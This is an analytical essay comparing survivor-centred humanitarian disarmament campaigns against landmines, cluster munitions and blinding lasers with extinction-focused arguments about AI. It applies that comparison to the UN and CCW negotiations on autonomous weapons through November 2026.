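# Victims or all humanity: humanitarian disarmament and extinction framings of military AI

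## Two ways of arguing for limits on AI in war

Humanitarian disarmament is an approach to weapons law that aims to prevent and remedy human suffering rather than chiefly to serve the security of states. Its best-known results are the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), and people maimed by those weapons were prominent in both campaigns. Since 2012, some of the organisations behind the two bans have sought a treaty on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Over the same period, others, many of them AI researchers and heads of technology companies, have warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Both arguments are now made in the debate on military AI, and campaigners and scholars disagree about whether they help or hinder each other.

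### A survivor's speech and a one-sentence statement

In September 2025, Umarbek Pulodov, from Tajikistan, spoke in Geneva to diplomats from the states that have joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. More than thirty years earlier, when he was a young child, a submunition (one of the small bombs that a cluster munition scatters) came through the roof of his family's house and exploded. In *Opening Remarks by Mr. Umarbek Pulodov, Cluster Munition Coalition*, Pulodov (2025) said the explosion killed his brother and two other relatives, injured everyone else in the room and took one of his eyes. He told the diplomats, "I don't want pity—I want progress," and asked states to condemn any use of the weapon, to join the treaty if they had not, and to include survivors in the policies that affect them.

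The second text is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The preamble, which is more than twice as long as the statement according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explains that the statement is short because people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text might open the discussion.

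The two texts are useful as models because people who argue about military AI tend to take one approach or the other, though neither text is about AI weapons. Pulodov spoke about a munition that needs no software, and the 2023 statement mentions war only in its comparison with nuclear weapons.

The two arguments differ in whom they describe as being in danger. Pulodov spoke of people in particular places: his brother, his guests, and the families who may live where the next cluster bomb falls. Human Rights Watch, in *Cluster Munitions* (2026), reported that the weapon killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025 in nine countries, seven of them in Asia. Of those whose status the researchers could record, 87 percent were civilians. The 2023 statement is about everyone alive and doesn't single out any group.

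The two arguments also differ in the timing of the harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the cluster munition treaty's members in 2025 that these weapons are "not an abstract or theoretical threat". Human extinction has no precedent, so those who warn of it have to argue from what AI systems may become. They do not necessarily deny present harms. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, spoke of grappling with immediate risks such as malicious use and misinformation while also confronting a possible threat to human existence. Of these risks, the statement that people signed mentions only the threat to human existence.

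Pulodov had the authority of someone injured by the weapon, and he also claimed to speak "for the many who never got the chance". Extinction would leave no survivors to testify, so others have to speak in advance on everyone's behalf. In 2023 these were experts and executives. The announcement post, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, lists the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The last three run companies that build the systems at issue. Nobody from the cluster munition industry has a comparable role in arguing for a ban on cluster munitions.

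The two ways of arguing can overlap, because survivors have also appealed to a danger that their listeners share. Branislav Kapetanović, a Serbian deminer injured by a cluster munition, addressed governments before the final negotiations on the ban in 2008. In *Cluster Bomb Survivor Speaks*, he told delegates who might think the problem belonged to distant wars that there were "no guarantees that any of us will be spared". He used this shared danger to support a case that rested on people already dead or injured.

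Extinction framing, by contrast, presents AI chiefly as a danger to the survival of the whole human species. The 2023 statement is the standard example. (Existential risk, a related notion from philosophy, is broader and also includes the permanent loss of humanity's future potential.) Critics claim that extinction framing hides people who are already harmed or targeted with AI-assisted force, many of them in the Global South. Defenders reply that a danger shared by everyone can win allies whom the suffering of particular groups does not. Both claims could be true, since the same appeal might bring in new supporters and push the victims out of view. Much therefore depends on whether attention to one danger reduces attention to the other, and on which allies a treaty still lacks.

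### Which weapons, and whose countries

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its software compares sensor data with a stored description of a target, and the weapon fires if the two match. For example, a drone might circle over an area and strike any vehicle whose heat signature and movement fit the stored profile. A drone whose remote pilot picks the target and fires does not meet the definition, however advanced it is. The definition does not require AI, as the Turkish channel Anews points out, though AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain.

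Humanitarian organisations are concerned mainly about what the user of an autonomous weapon does not know. According to the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the person who activates such a weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. Pulodov made almost the same complaint about cluster bombs: "the soldier loses any control over who gets hurt". This similarity helps explain why campaigners against older weapons found it natural to oppose autonomous ones too.

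A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to people who formally decide whether to attack. The example most often in dispute is Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza to generate lists of people to target. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*, a commentary from an international alliance of civil society groups, says algorithmic systems in Gaza have produced lists of up to 37,000 targets. It also treats Lavender as an autonomous weapon, which is a mistake under the definitions above because officers formally approve the strikes, though their approval may become a formality. Governments in Geneva are discussing weapons that select and attack targets on their own, so a treaty limited to those weapons might do nothing for the people in CIVICUS Lens' leading case of present harm.

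It is harder to establish how widely armies already use autonomous weapons. The ICRC describes them as "already a reality". The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), is more cautious. Activists report that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflict zones, but such weapons have not been widely deployed. Anews adds that public information often does not show how far a human took part in a given attack. Autonomous weapons therefore fall between the cases described in the two opening texts, because they already exist but nobody can produce a casualty count for them like the one for cluster munitions.

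The Global South is a political label for the formerly colonised and poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. These countries are not a single bloc, and they have taken different positions in the weapons talks. Brazil, Mexico and Panama joined in proposing treaty negotiations in November 2026, but India voted against the first General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2023, and CIVICUS Lens counts it among the states that have persistently blocked progress. Anyone who claims to speak for the Global South on this question has to say which governments, or which people under them, they mean.

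### The organisations

Stop Killer Robots, founded in 2012, is the main campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It unites more than 270 organisations and academic partners in over 70 countries, according to CIVICUS Lens. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the Cluster Munition Coalition, work alongside it.

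The ICRC, a neutral body whose task is to protect victims of armed conflict and promote the laws of war, takes a similar position. It calls on states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target humans directly, and to restrict the others by type of target, area, duration and scale of use. Governments give its views particular weight because it has an official role under the Geneva Conventions and does not campaign like an advocacy group.

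The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation whose founders include the physicist and machine-learning researcher Max Tegmark, works on both autonomous weapons and the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction. That makes it the clearest link between the two lines of argument, and a test of whether one organisation can pursue both without neglecting one for the other.

These groups do not always keep to one framing in public. After the Geneva conference of November 2026, the Los Angeles Times quoted Tegmark complaining that states were content to talk "while these weapons enable atrocities", which is an argument about present victims. A week earlier, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch had spoken of "existential dangers" from autonomous weapons in the organisation's press release *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). "Existential" may only mean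 "very grave" here, and a press release is weak evidence that the organisation has changed its doctrine. The ICRC also puts part of its case under the heading "A threat to people everywhere". Humanitarian organisations evidently see some use in appealing to everyone, though none of these examples presents extinction as the chief danger.

### Where the talks stand

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict or prohibit particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members began informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts, a standing body of state delegates, which has met since 2017. The CCW works by consensus, so any single member can block a decision.

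The United Nations General Assembly has no such rule, and supporters of a treaty have used its votes to show how many they are. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on resolutions about weapons before the full Assembly does.

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | States that voted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
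| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/57 in December 2025, with seven states abstaining, including China and Türkiye. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the Assembly called on CCW members to work towards completing a set of elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". An AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026), reported that the First Committee called for the negotiations themselves in October 2026. Support has hardly changed since 2024.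 Opposition has changed more, because the United States and Israel voted against the third and fourth resolutions but not the first two.

On the day it adopted Resolution 80/57, the Assembly also demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. This vote came closer to addressing a danger on the scale of extinction than any vote on autonomous weapons, but it drew less support, with 118 in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The gap is weak evidence about the effect of framing, because six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons and had their own reasons to vote no.

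In September 2026 the expert group agreed on a text, backed by nearly 130 countries, that defines lethal autonomous weapons systems, as AFP reported in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The next step was up to the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged members to move towards a legally binding instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that members open negotiations.

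Early on 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. The verb was a compromise because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", as the conference's president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend the instrument's legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol. Reuters reported in The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) that around 100 countries supported the move and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, welcomed a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots lamented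 a "watered-down mandate".

Because the CCW works by consensus, an argument for limits, whether about victims or all humanity, has to persuade the few governments that refuse to negotiate, some of which are leading developers of these weapons. Winning sympathy among the 163 states already in favour of negotiations changes little. States could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had already named the General Assembly as a possible place to start. A majority there could proceed without the United States, Russia and Israel, though those three might never join the resulting treaty.

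## How survivors shaped the landmine and cluster munition bans

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions both include duties towards people injured by the weapons. Survivors campaigned for both treaties, but it is hard to establish how much they influenced the outcome, partly because most people who have written about the bans also helped to win them.

### Security, hybrid and humanitarian treaties

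Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Harvard Law School and Human Rights Watch, took part in the cluster munition talks. Her paper *Ending Civilian Suffering* (2010) divides modern weapons treaties into three types by purpose. One type, which she calls security treaties, gets rid of a weapon mainly because it threatens states. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, protects civilians too, but governments negotiated it during the Cold War chiefly to remove a threat to themselves.

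Hybrid treaties combine security with concern for the people weapons injure. Docherty's main example is the CCW, where talks on autonomous weapons now take place. Its protocols mostly restrict how armies use a weapon and leave them free to make and store it. Its members often speak of "striking a balance between military and humanitarian considerations". Humanitarian treaties, the third type, aim to end civilian suffering. In 2010 Docherty named only two, the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

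The types overlap, as Docherty acknowledged, and governments may join the same treaty for different reasons. Provisions are easier to check than purposes, and she found three kinds of provision that mark the humanitarian type. The treaties ban all use, production, transfer and stockpiling of the weapon. They also require members to reduce the harm it has already done, by clearing unexploded munitions and assisting victims. Finally, members must help one another carry out these duties, so a rich member might pay for clearance in a poor one. Older treaties had some of these features. For instance, the Biological Weapons Convention bans production and stockpiling, and a 2003 CCW protocol covers explosives left behind after a war. Docherty claims that the two humanitarian treaties combined and strengthened these elements.

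### How victim assistance entered the landmine treaty

Victim assistance is a treaty duty to give victims medical care, rehabilitation, and social and economic support. No disarmament treaty included this duty before 1997, and the Mine Ban Treaty nearly left it out, according to *The origins and influence of victim assistance* (Docherty and Sanders-Zakre, 2022).

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition founded in 1992, wanted a complete ban. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) tightened their rules on mines in 1996, but many governments and campaigners thought the result too weak, and a group of states took the issue outside the United Nations. Jerry White and Kenneth Rutherford, who had both survived landmine explosions, set up the Landmine Survivors Network that same year to make sure the campaign represented people like them. Some governments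 and fellow campaigners opposed a duty to assist victims or took no interest in it.

The first draft of the treaty, presented in Brussels in June 1997, contained no such duty. The network protested with Handicap International and other aid organisations. By the end of the conference they had persuaded South Africa and the ICRC that the treaty must include victim assistance, and the text that states adopted in September included it. This is good evidence that pressure from survivors changed a treaty, although they did not act alone and much of the story comes from White and Rutherford's own account. The duty they won was modest, because only members "in a position to do so" have to provide assistance and the treaty does not specify how.

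### From casualty records to a ban

The campaign against cluster munitions began with evidence of the harm they did. While working on a Belgian ban in 2005 and 2006, Stan Brabant of Handicap International Belgium realised that nobody had a global picture of civilian casualties. His organisation compiled one with Norwegian funding. According to Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009), it confirmed 13,306 casualties, almost 98 percent of them civilians, and estimated the true total at between 55,000 and 100,000. The civilian share may differ among the far larger number of casualties that nobody recorded. Still, governments could no longer treat civilian deaths as isolated accidents.

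John Borrie, a United Nations researcher, attended the cluster munition negotiations and advised some of the governments that led them. Norway, which started the process, paid for his history. He is well informed but has some stake in the story. His account is more credible because he gives survivors less credit for the ban than one might expect.

The campaign next moved to a new forum. Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in the summer of 2006 made the problem urgent, but that November CCW members agreed only to keep discussing it. Norway then announced its own conference. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 of the 49 states present promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 that would prohibit cluster munitions causing "unacceptable harm to civilians". No single state could veto the treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan did not attend.

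The new forum also attracted different participants. Western countries predominated in Oslo, but 138 states registered for the Vienna meeting in December 2007, many of them developing countries that worried more about the weapon's effects than its military value. Meanwhile, the CCW had begun its own talks. Borrie (2008) noted in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* that by January 2008 delegates there had a one-page draft definition of the weapon with 40 pairs of square brackets around disputed wording.

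Survivors had more opportunity to speak in the new process. At CCW meetings, the few who came sat at the back with the campaigners and occasionally spoke at the end of a session. In October 2007, survivors addressed delegates from 37 governments at a Belgrade conference for countries affected by cluster munitions. Slađan Vučković, a Serbian deminer, described checking a car that cluster bombs had hit in 1999. He found blood and a child's bag of toys on the back seat and, under it, a bottle with a little milk left in it. A submunition injured Vučković soon afterwards. One delegate later recalled that most people in the room had felt like crying.

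The governments leading the process then shifted the burden of proof. Britain, France, Germany and several other governments hoped to give up their older cluster munitions, which British officials called "dumb cluster munitions", and keep newer ones designed to self-destruct if they failed to explode on landing. They read an early draft of the treaty as a ban on only some types. The Vienna draft instead banned every cluster munition and left three blank lines for exceptions. A government that wanted to keep a weapon now had to propose an exception and persuade the others to accept it. If they could not agree, the weapon stayed banned, whereas disagreement in the CCW leaves a weapon legal.

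At the same meeting, researchers presented a study of the M-85, an Israeli submunition with a self-destruct device that several governments considered especially reliable. Norwegian People's Aid, Norwegian defence scientists and Colin King, a British bomb disposal expert, had examined what was left of M-85s used in southern Lebanon. About one in ten had failed to explode, ten times the failure rate that the weapon's defenders relied on. Borrie judged that the study "effectively won the burden of proof battle". Its evidence was technical and would have been just as persuasive if no survivor had been present.

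On 30 May 2008 in Dublin, 107 governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its members must destroy their stockpiles within eight years, though they can ask for more time. They must also assist the victims in areas under their control, a much firmer duty than the one in the Mine Ban Treaty.

### The Ban Advocates in Dublin

Vučković spoke in Belgrade as one of the Ban Advocates, a group of survivors and relatives whom Handicap International Belgium had brought together to take part in the negotiations. *Implementing the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (Vignard, Brabant and colleagues, 2010) dates the group's start, as a pilot project, to September 2007. Brabant, who co-founded the project, wrote the chapter on it. He introduced the group on the blog Disarmament Insight in October 2007 and said the official launch would follow in December. Umarbek Pulodov, a member of the first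 group, was still addressing diplomats in 2025.

Soraj Ghulam Habib, from Afghanistan, was sixteen when he spoke at a preparatory meeting in Wellington in February 2008. He had lost both legs to an unexploded submunition, and doctors had at first advised his father not to try to save him. He told the delegates that people at home laughed at him and took him for a beggar. Then he asked whether they still wanted to discuss "exceptions", "transition periods" and "interoperability". A transition period would have let states keep using the weapon for some years after joining the treaty. Interoperability meant taking part in military operations with allies that had not given it up.

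The final negotiations opened in Dublin three months later. Experts from the Cluster Munition Coalition, the main alliance of campaigners, helped argue over the weapon's definition, but the Ban Advocates were not allowed to speak in the formal talks on the prohibition. They met delegations privately instead, concentrating on governments that had doubts about a complete ban. According to Brabant's chapter in Vignard and colleagues, these delegations' attitudes changed from day to day. On the last day John Duncan, the British ambassador, wrote to the survivors that during the 1999 Kosovo campaign he had been unaware of the weapon's effects after a war, and that their "fortitude and good humour" had inspired him.

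Habib later said of the treaty's adoption, "I felt as if I found my missing legs again." He had won part of what he asked for in Wellington. The treaty has no transition period, but it allows members to join operations with states that still use cluster munitions, and its definition excludes some advanced weapons with submunitions. That December, Afghanistan signed after what Brabant described as intense lobbying by a Ban Advocate.

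### Did testimony change the text?

Duncan's letter shows that the survivors affected one negotiator, but not that they changed British policy. On the day the conference opened, several retired British generals called in *The Times* for a ban. Two days later the prime minister's spokesman announced a review of the remaining British weapons. Newspapers and campaigners were also pressing the government. Any of these pressures could have changed the government's position without the private meetings in Dublin.

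A 2009 external evaluation of the Ban Advocates collected diplomats' recollections. One respondent said the survivors "got us away from victims as numbers". Psychologists have studied this effect in experiments on identifiable victims. The evaluator concluded that personal contact can influence governments "alongside other factors". This cautious finding rests largely on what participants said about their own motives.

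The treaty's wording allows a stricter test of survivors' influence. Brabant argued that the list of duties in Article 5(2) echoes what Dejan Dikic, another Ban Advocate, requested in Wellington. Many of the same ideas also appear in two older texts that Docherty and Sanders-Zakre examined: the Nairobi Action Plan, which members of the Mine Ban Treaty adopted in 2004, and the 2006 Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities.

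| Element of the 2008 treaty | Earlier source | Request by the Ban Advocates |
|---|---|---|
| An article on victim assistance | Draft treaty, May 2007 | None; the group did not yet exist |
| Collecting data on victims | Nairobi Action Plan, 2004 | October 2007 |
| Involving victims in decisions | Disability convention, 2006 | February 2008 |
| One government office to coordinate assistance | Disability convention, 2006 | February 2008 |
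| A national plan with a budget and timetable | None; Docherty and Sanders-Zakre call it new | February 2008 (plan and timetable) |

The last row is the best case for direct influence, but even that is uncertain. According to a note in Brabant's chapter, the final wording of Article 5(2) came largely from a proposal by 14 states, 12 of them Latin American. Those states may have taken the idea of a national plan from Dikic, but Brabant offers no evidence of this. Rutherford, the landmine survivor, took part in all three negotiations and attributed the improvement over the Mine Ban Treaty "in large part" to the disability convention.

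Rutherford's explanation still leaves a role for landmine survivors, because they had also lobbied for the disability convention and secured a reference in it to peer support, the help that people with similar injuries give one another. Their influence on the 2008 treaty was therefore partly indirect and began years before the Ban Advocates existed. On the available evidence, survivors did more to shape the treaty's duties towards victims than to decide which weapons it would ban.

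### The legal definition of a victim

Article 2(1) of the Convention on Cluster Munitions counts as victims "all persons" whom the weapon's use has killed or harmed in one of several ways. The harm may be an injury to body or mind, a financial loss, exclusion from society, or a serious obstacle to exercising their rights. The definition includes "affected families and communities" as well as the people directly hit.

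If a submunition kills a farmer in his field, he is a victim under the Convention on Cluster Munitions. So is his daughter if seeing the explosion leaves her with a psychological injury, and so is his widow, because she has lost the family's income. A neighbour may also be a victim if he can no longer safely plant the field next door, although a casualty list would show only the farmer's death. The definition covers only harm caused by cluster munitions, so it excludes a person maimed by a landmine. But the treaty forbids governments to favour either group when they provide assistance, and any difference in treatment must reflect people's needs.

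Dušica Vučković, Slađan's wife, had asked in Wellington whether the victim was only the injured person or also "the ones close to that person". The definition includes both, as she hoped. She may have influenced it, but states had already promised care for "survivors and their communities" in the Oslo declaration a year earlier. Docherty and Sanders-Zakre also see a resemblance between the definition and the disability convention, which defines discrimination by its effect on people's rights.

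The main duty to assist victims falls on the state where they live, even if another country dropped the bombs. Other member states must help if they are in a position to do so. Dikic had wanted "the countries that use cluster munitions" to bear more of the responsibility. Many campaigners prefer to call those who lived "survivors", and Docherty and Sanders-Zakre call the term "victim assistance" disempowering. In law, though, "victim" has the advantage of including the dead and the bereaved.

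### Criticisms of the method

Some critics object that campaigns put survivors on display. Rutherford complained during the landmine talks that people treated survivors as "poster children" for the harm mines do. According to Borrie, members of the Cluster Munition Coalition had similar fears about the Ban Advocates. The coalition also had a tactical motive for involving survivors, because its leaders were mostly white, Western and able-bodied, and governments reluctant to accept a ban might have found them easier to dismiss than survivors. Borrie admitted that the survivors' stories brought him close to tears, and that the analytical part of his mind resented it.

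Brabant and his colleagues shared the concern about exploitation and gave survivors a say in decisions about their roles. They later offered a ten-day course on managing projects and influencing officials that included individual coaching and an introduction to the psychology of trauma. Some Ban Advocates took on technical work. Mina Žunac, for example, urged states at a 2009 conference in Berlin to have a plan for destroying their stockpiles within a year of the treaty's entry into force. These measures address the worry about consent fairly well but the worry about power less completely, because the survivors depended on an aid organisation for training and travel and could not speak in the formal talks on the prohibition.

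A second criticism is that campaigners prefer sympathetic civilians to injured fighters. The emphasis on civilians is fairly recent. Docherty pointed out that the weapons agreements of 1868 to 1925 were mainly meant to spare wounded soldiers. In her own article, she refers to "innocent victims of war", a phrase that leaves open what the law should do for other victims. Campaigners also emphasized the figure of 98 percent civilian casualties, and a much lower share would have helped their case less.

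Some of the campaign's best-known speakers, however, were soldiers or their relatives. Branislav Kapetanović lost his hands and feet while clearing bombs for the Serbian army. Lynn Bradach, an American who spoke with the Ban Advocates, lost her son, a marine, to a submunition dropped by his own side. But Kapetanović and Vučković were injured while protecting civilians, and people hurt while fighting were much less prominent. The criticism therefore applies only partly to the campaign's choice of speakers, and even less to the treaty, whose definition of a victim covers "all persons", including fighters.

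In *Humanitarian Disarmament and the Era of Disarmament Without Disarmament*, a 2021 encyclopedia entry, Neil Cooper objects to humanitarian disarmament as a method. He argues that humanitarian law gives military necessity as much weight as the protection of civilians. Bans based on it, he says, make particular weapons illegitimate but leave war and preparation for war legitimate. He contrasts landmines, which armies used to consider unexceptional, with "apex" weapons that are central to a state's security, and treats the 2017 nuclear ban as a separate case. If he is right, such bans will tend to cover weapons that powerful states can do without.

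The stockpile figures partly support this conclusion. According to Vignard and colleagues, states that had signed the cluster munition treaty by 2010 held about 117 million submunitions in known stocks. The United States, which had not signed, held 730 million. No figures were available for Russia or China. The treaty's terms also support the conclusion. Germany was already moving to more advanced weapons with sensors that find individual targets, and the treaty exempts those that meet several conditions, including a limit of nine submunitions per weapon. The clause on joint operations protected alliances with the United States.

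On the other hand, governments gave up a large number of submunitions, 117 million, and some had fought to keep them. Britain had used cluster munitions in Kosovo in 1999 and in Iraq in 2003, and defended its M-85s until almost the end of the negotiations. Destroying submunitions also prevents deaths and injuries even if the treaty does not abolish war. Cooper's argument is more persuasive about the states that stayed outside the treaty. Governments can decline to join a treaty negotiated without a veto, and those that most value the weapon have the strongest reason to stay out.

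### Stockpiles destroyed, treaties abandoned

By 2025, 94 members of the Mine Ban Treaty had destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines and 32 had finished clearing their land, according to *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Armies could have laid the stockpiled mines in later wars, so destroying them probably prevented many injuries, though nobody can count how many.

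The same guide, published in May 2026, reports that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026, and that Lithuania also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Ukraine suspended its participation in the mine treaty in July 2025, which the guide describes as unlawful. All these governments cited national security. The five that withdrew border Russia, whose full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had changed their view of what weapons they might need. This supports part of Cooper's case. The governments had been willing to do without mines while they felt fairly safe, and victims' testimony did not keep them in the treaty once that changed.

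Docherty was the guide's lead author, and its evidence comes from interviews with 14 campaigners in Europe, the Americas and the Middle East, who described difficulties that directly affect survivors. Alma Taslidžan of Humanity & Inclusion (formerly Handicap International, which started the Ban Advocates) said that after large funding cuts her organisation could not do research or "bring survivors to conferences" as it wanted. Campaigners also reported stricter visa rules, especially for the United States, and fewer passes to important meetings. The guide recommends recorded messages and online participation as substitutes. Neither would have allowed the private meetings with wavering delegations that the Ban Advocates relied on in Dublin.

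The authors still want campaigns to keep their humanitarian focus, but they accept that "humanitarian arguments alone may not persuade policymakers and the public". Their advice comes from experience as campaigners, not from an experiment, though the withdrawals make it credible. They suggest adding appeals to national interest, not to the survival of humanity. For example, they argue that a ban protects a country's own soldiers and civilians by keeping a harmful weapon out of an enemy's arsenal. That works only if the enemy joins the ban, and Russia never joined the Mine Ban Treaty.

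## Who counts as a victim of an AI weapon

In *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW members, Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons while acknowledging that they "do not exist yet". Campaigners against landmines had introduced delegates to people who had lost their legs, but the campaign against "killer robots" wanted a ban before it knew of anyone such a weapon had hurt.

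Armies now use autonomous weapons in some conflicts, according to *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* in Issues in Science and Technology, but it is harder to know whom they have harmed. A surgeon can often recognise a landmine injury, whereas a drone leaves the same wounds and wreckage whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

Some campaigners instead point to the victims of older weapons. An article published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) begins with Afghan children maimed by mines that soldiers laid decades earlier. It then quotes Peter Asaro, one of the committee's founders, on "the right not to be killed by a machine". The comparison has some merit, since a mine also explodes without anyone deciding to kill the person who steps on it. But those children are victims of a weapon that most states have already banned.

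### Bodily harm and gatekeepers

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the American political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued that international campaigns do best on issues of legal equality of opportunity and bodily harm to vulnerable people. Campaigns against bodily harm do especially well when a short, clear causal chain shows who is responsible. Activists found it fairly easy, for example, to hold the World Bank responsible for damage from projects it had funded, but harder to blame the International Monetary Fund for hunger or food riots, because more steps separated the Fund from those harms.

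Landmines fit this account well because someone loses a leg by treading on a mine that an army laid. For years, the person injured by an autonomous weapon was hypothetical. The causal chain is also longer, and includes programmers, the people who chose the training data, a commander, and whoever switched the weapon on.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, puts more weight on who takes up a cause. She wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva in November 2012 that the most important single factor in whether a weapons campaign becomes prominent is whether Human Rights Watch and the ICRC are involved. Researchers call such organisations gatekeepers because smaller groups usually need their support to get attention.

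The campaign's early history supports her. Some academics had wanted a ban since at least 2004. ICRAC, an association of scientists and philosophers, proposed one in 2010, and the British group Article 36 did so in April 2012. The issue remained marginal until that November, when Human Rights Watch published a full report, *Losing Humanity*. Nobody had found a victim in the meantime, so victims can't explain why the issue gained prominence.

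Carpenter's book *"Lost" Causes* (2014) uses the campaign to help explain why some issues and not others attract global attention, a question she posed in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. She argues that gatekeepers' staff consider not only how many people are suffering but also whether a cause suits their mandate, whether governments will take it seriously, and what their partner organisations are doing. Autonomous weapons looked unpromising at first because they were hypothetical and sounded like science fiction. A less flattering explanation for the gatekeepers' change of mind is that campaigners who had won two bans were looking for another issue that suited their expertise.

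Once Human Rights Watch had adopted the cause, it chose an argument much like the ones Keck and Sikkink would recommend. Earlier critics had raised everything from the risk of more frequent wars to a right not to be killed by machines, but *Losing Humanity* concentrated on the protection of civilians. In the comments under Carpenter's post, a reader she addressed as Mark objected that this was a weak foundation, because machines might learn to spare civilians. He said the real reason to oppose robotic warfare was that it posed "a threat to humanity". Carpenter replied that experienced campaigners use whichever part of an argument is most likely to persuade a particular audience, and that Human Rights Watch's mandate and habits inclined it towards civilians. The choice between focusing on victims and focusing on humanity was therefore open from the start, and it depended partly on which organisation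 took up the issue.

Progress after that was slow. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed review conference, while campaigners against autonomous weapons stayed for two conference cycles. This delay is a poor test of Keck and Sikkink's theory because the lack of victims may not be its only cause. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* counts the COVID-19 pandemic among the campaign's special difficulties.

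### The blinding laser ban of 1995

Human Rights Watch's memorandum relied on a precedent from October 1995, when CCW members adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. According to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), this was the first time since 1868 that states had prohibited a weapon before its use on the battlefield. Louise Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the ICRC, which did much of the campaigning.

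The campaign against blinding lasers faced a similar problem at the start. When Sweden and Switzerland proposed in 1986 to declare the use of lasers against people illegal, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. One meeting compared blindness with other battle injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill him. In 1994 the ICRC published an eight-page brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?* Its cover showed soldiers blinded by chemical weapons in the First World War.

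The campaign did have real victims to show, though a different weapon had injured them. Showing them worked because the injury was the same. Most people can imagine going blind, and the World Blind Union and the Blinded Veterans Association supported the ban. But the people on the cover were soldiers, which made persuasion harder in one respect. Doswald-Beck found that officials readily accepted the need to protect civilians but struggled with the idea of limiting harm to enemy soldiers during combat.

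There may also have been an actual victim. During the conference, Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, described an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War who was looking through a rangefinder when he saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker and instantly went blind. The ICRC called him one of the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon. Yet Doswald-Beck wrote the following year that the ban had come before any battlefield use. Both statements could be true if the flash came from a laser built for another purpose, such as measuring distance, but neither account settles the matter.

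Evidence that laser weapons would soon be available probably influenced governments more than the victims did. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco marketed a "Portable Laser Disturber" with a sales leaflet advertising that it could injure an enemy's eyes. An American rifle-mounted laser, due for manufacture that year, could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thought these products ended many ministries' indifference.

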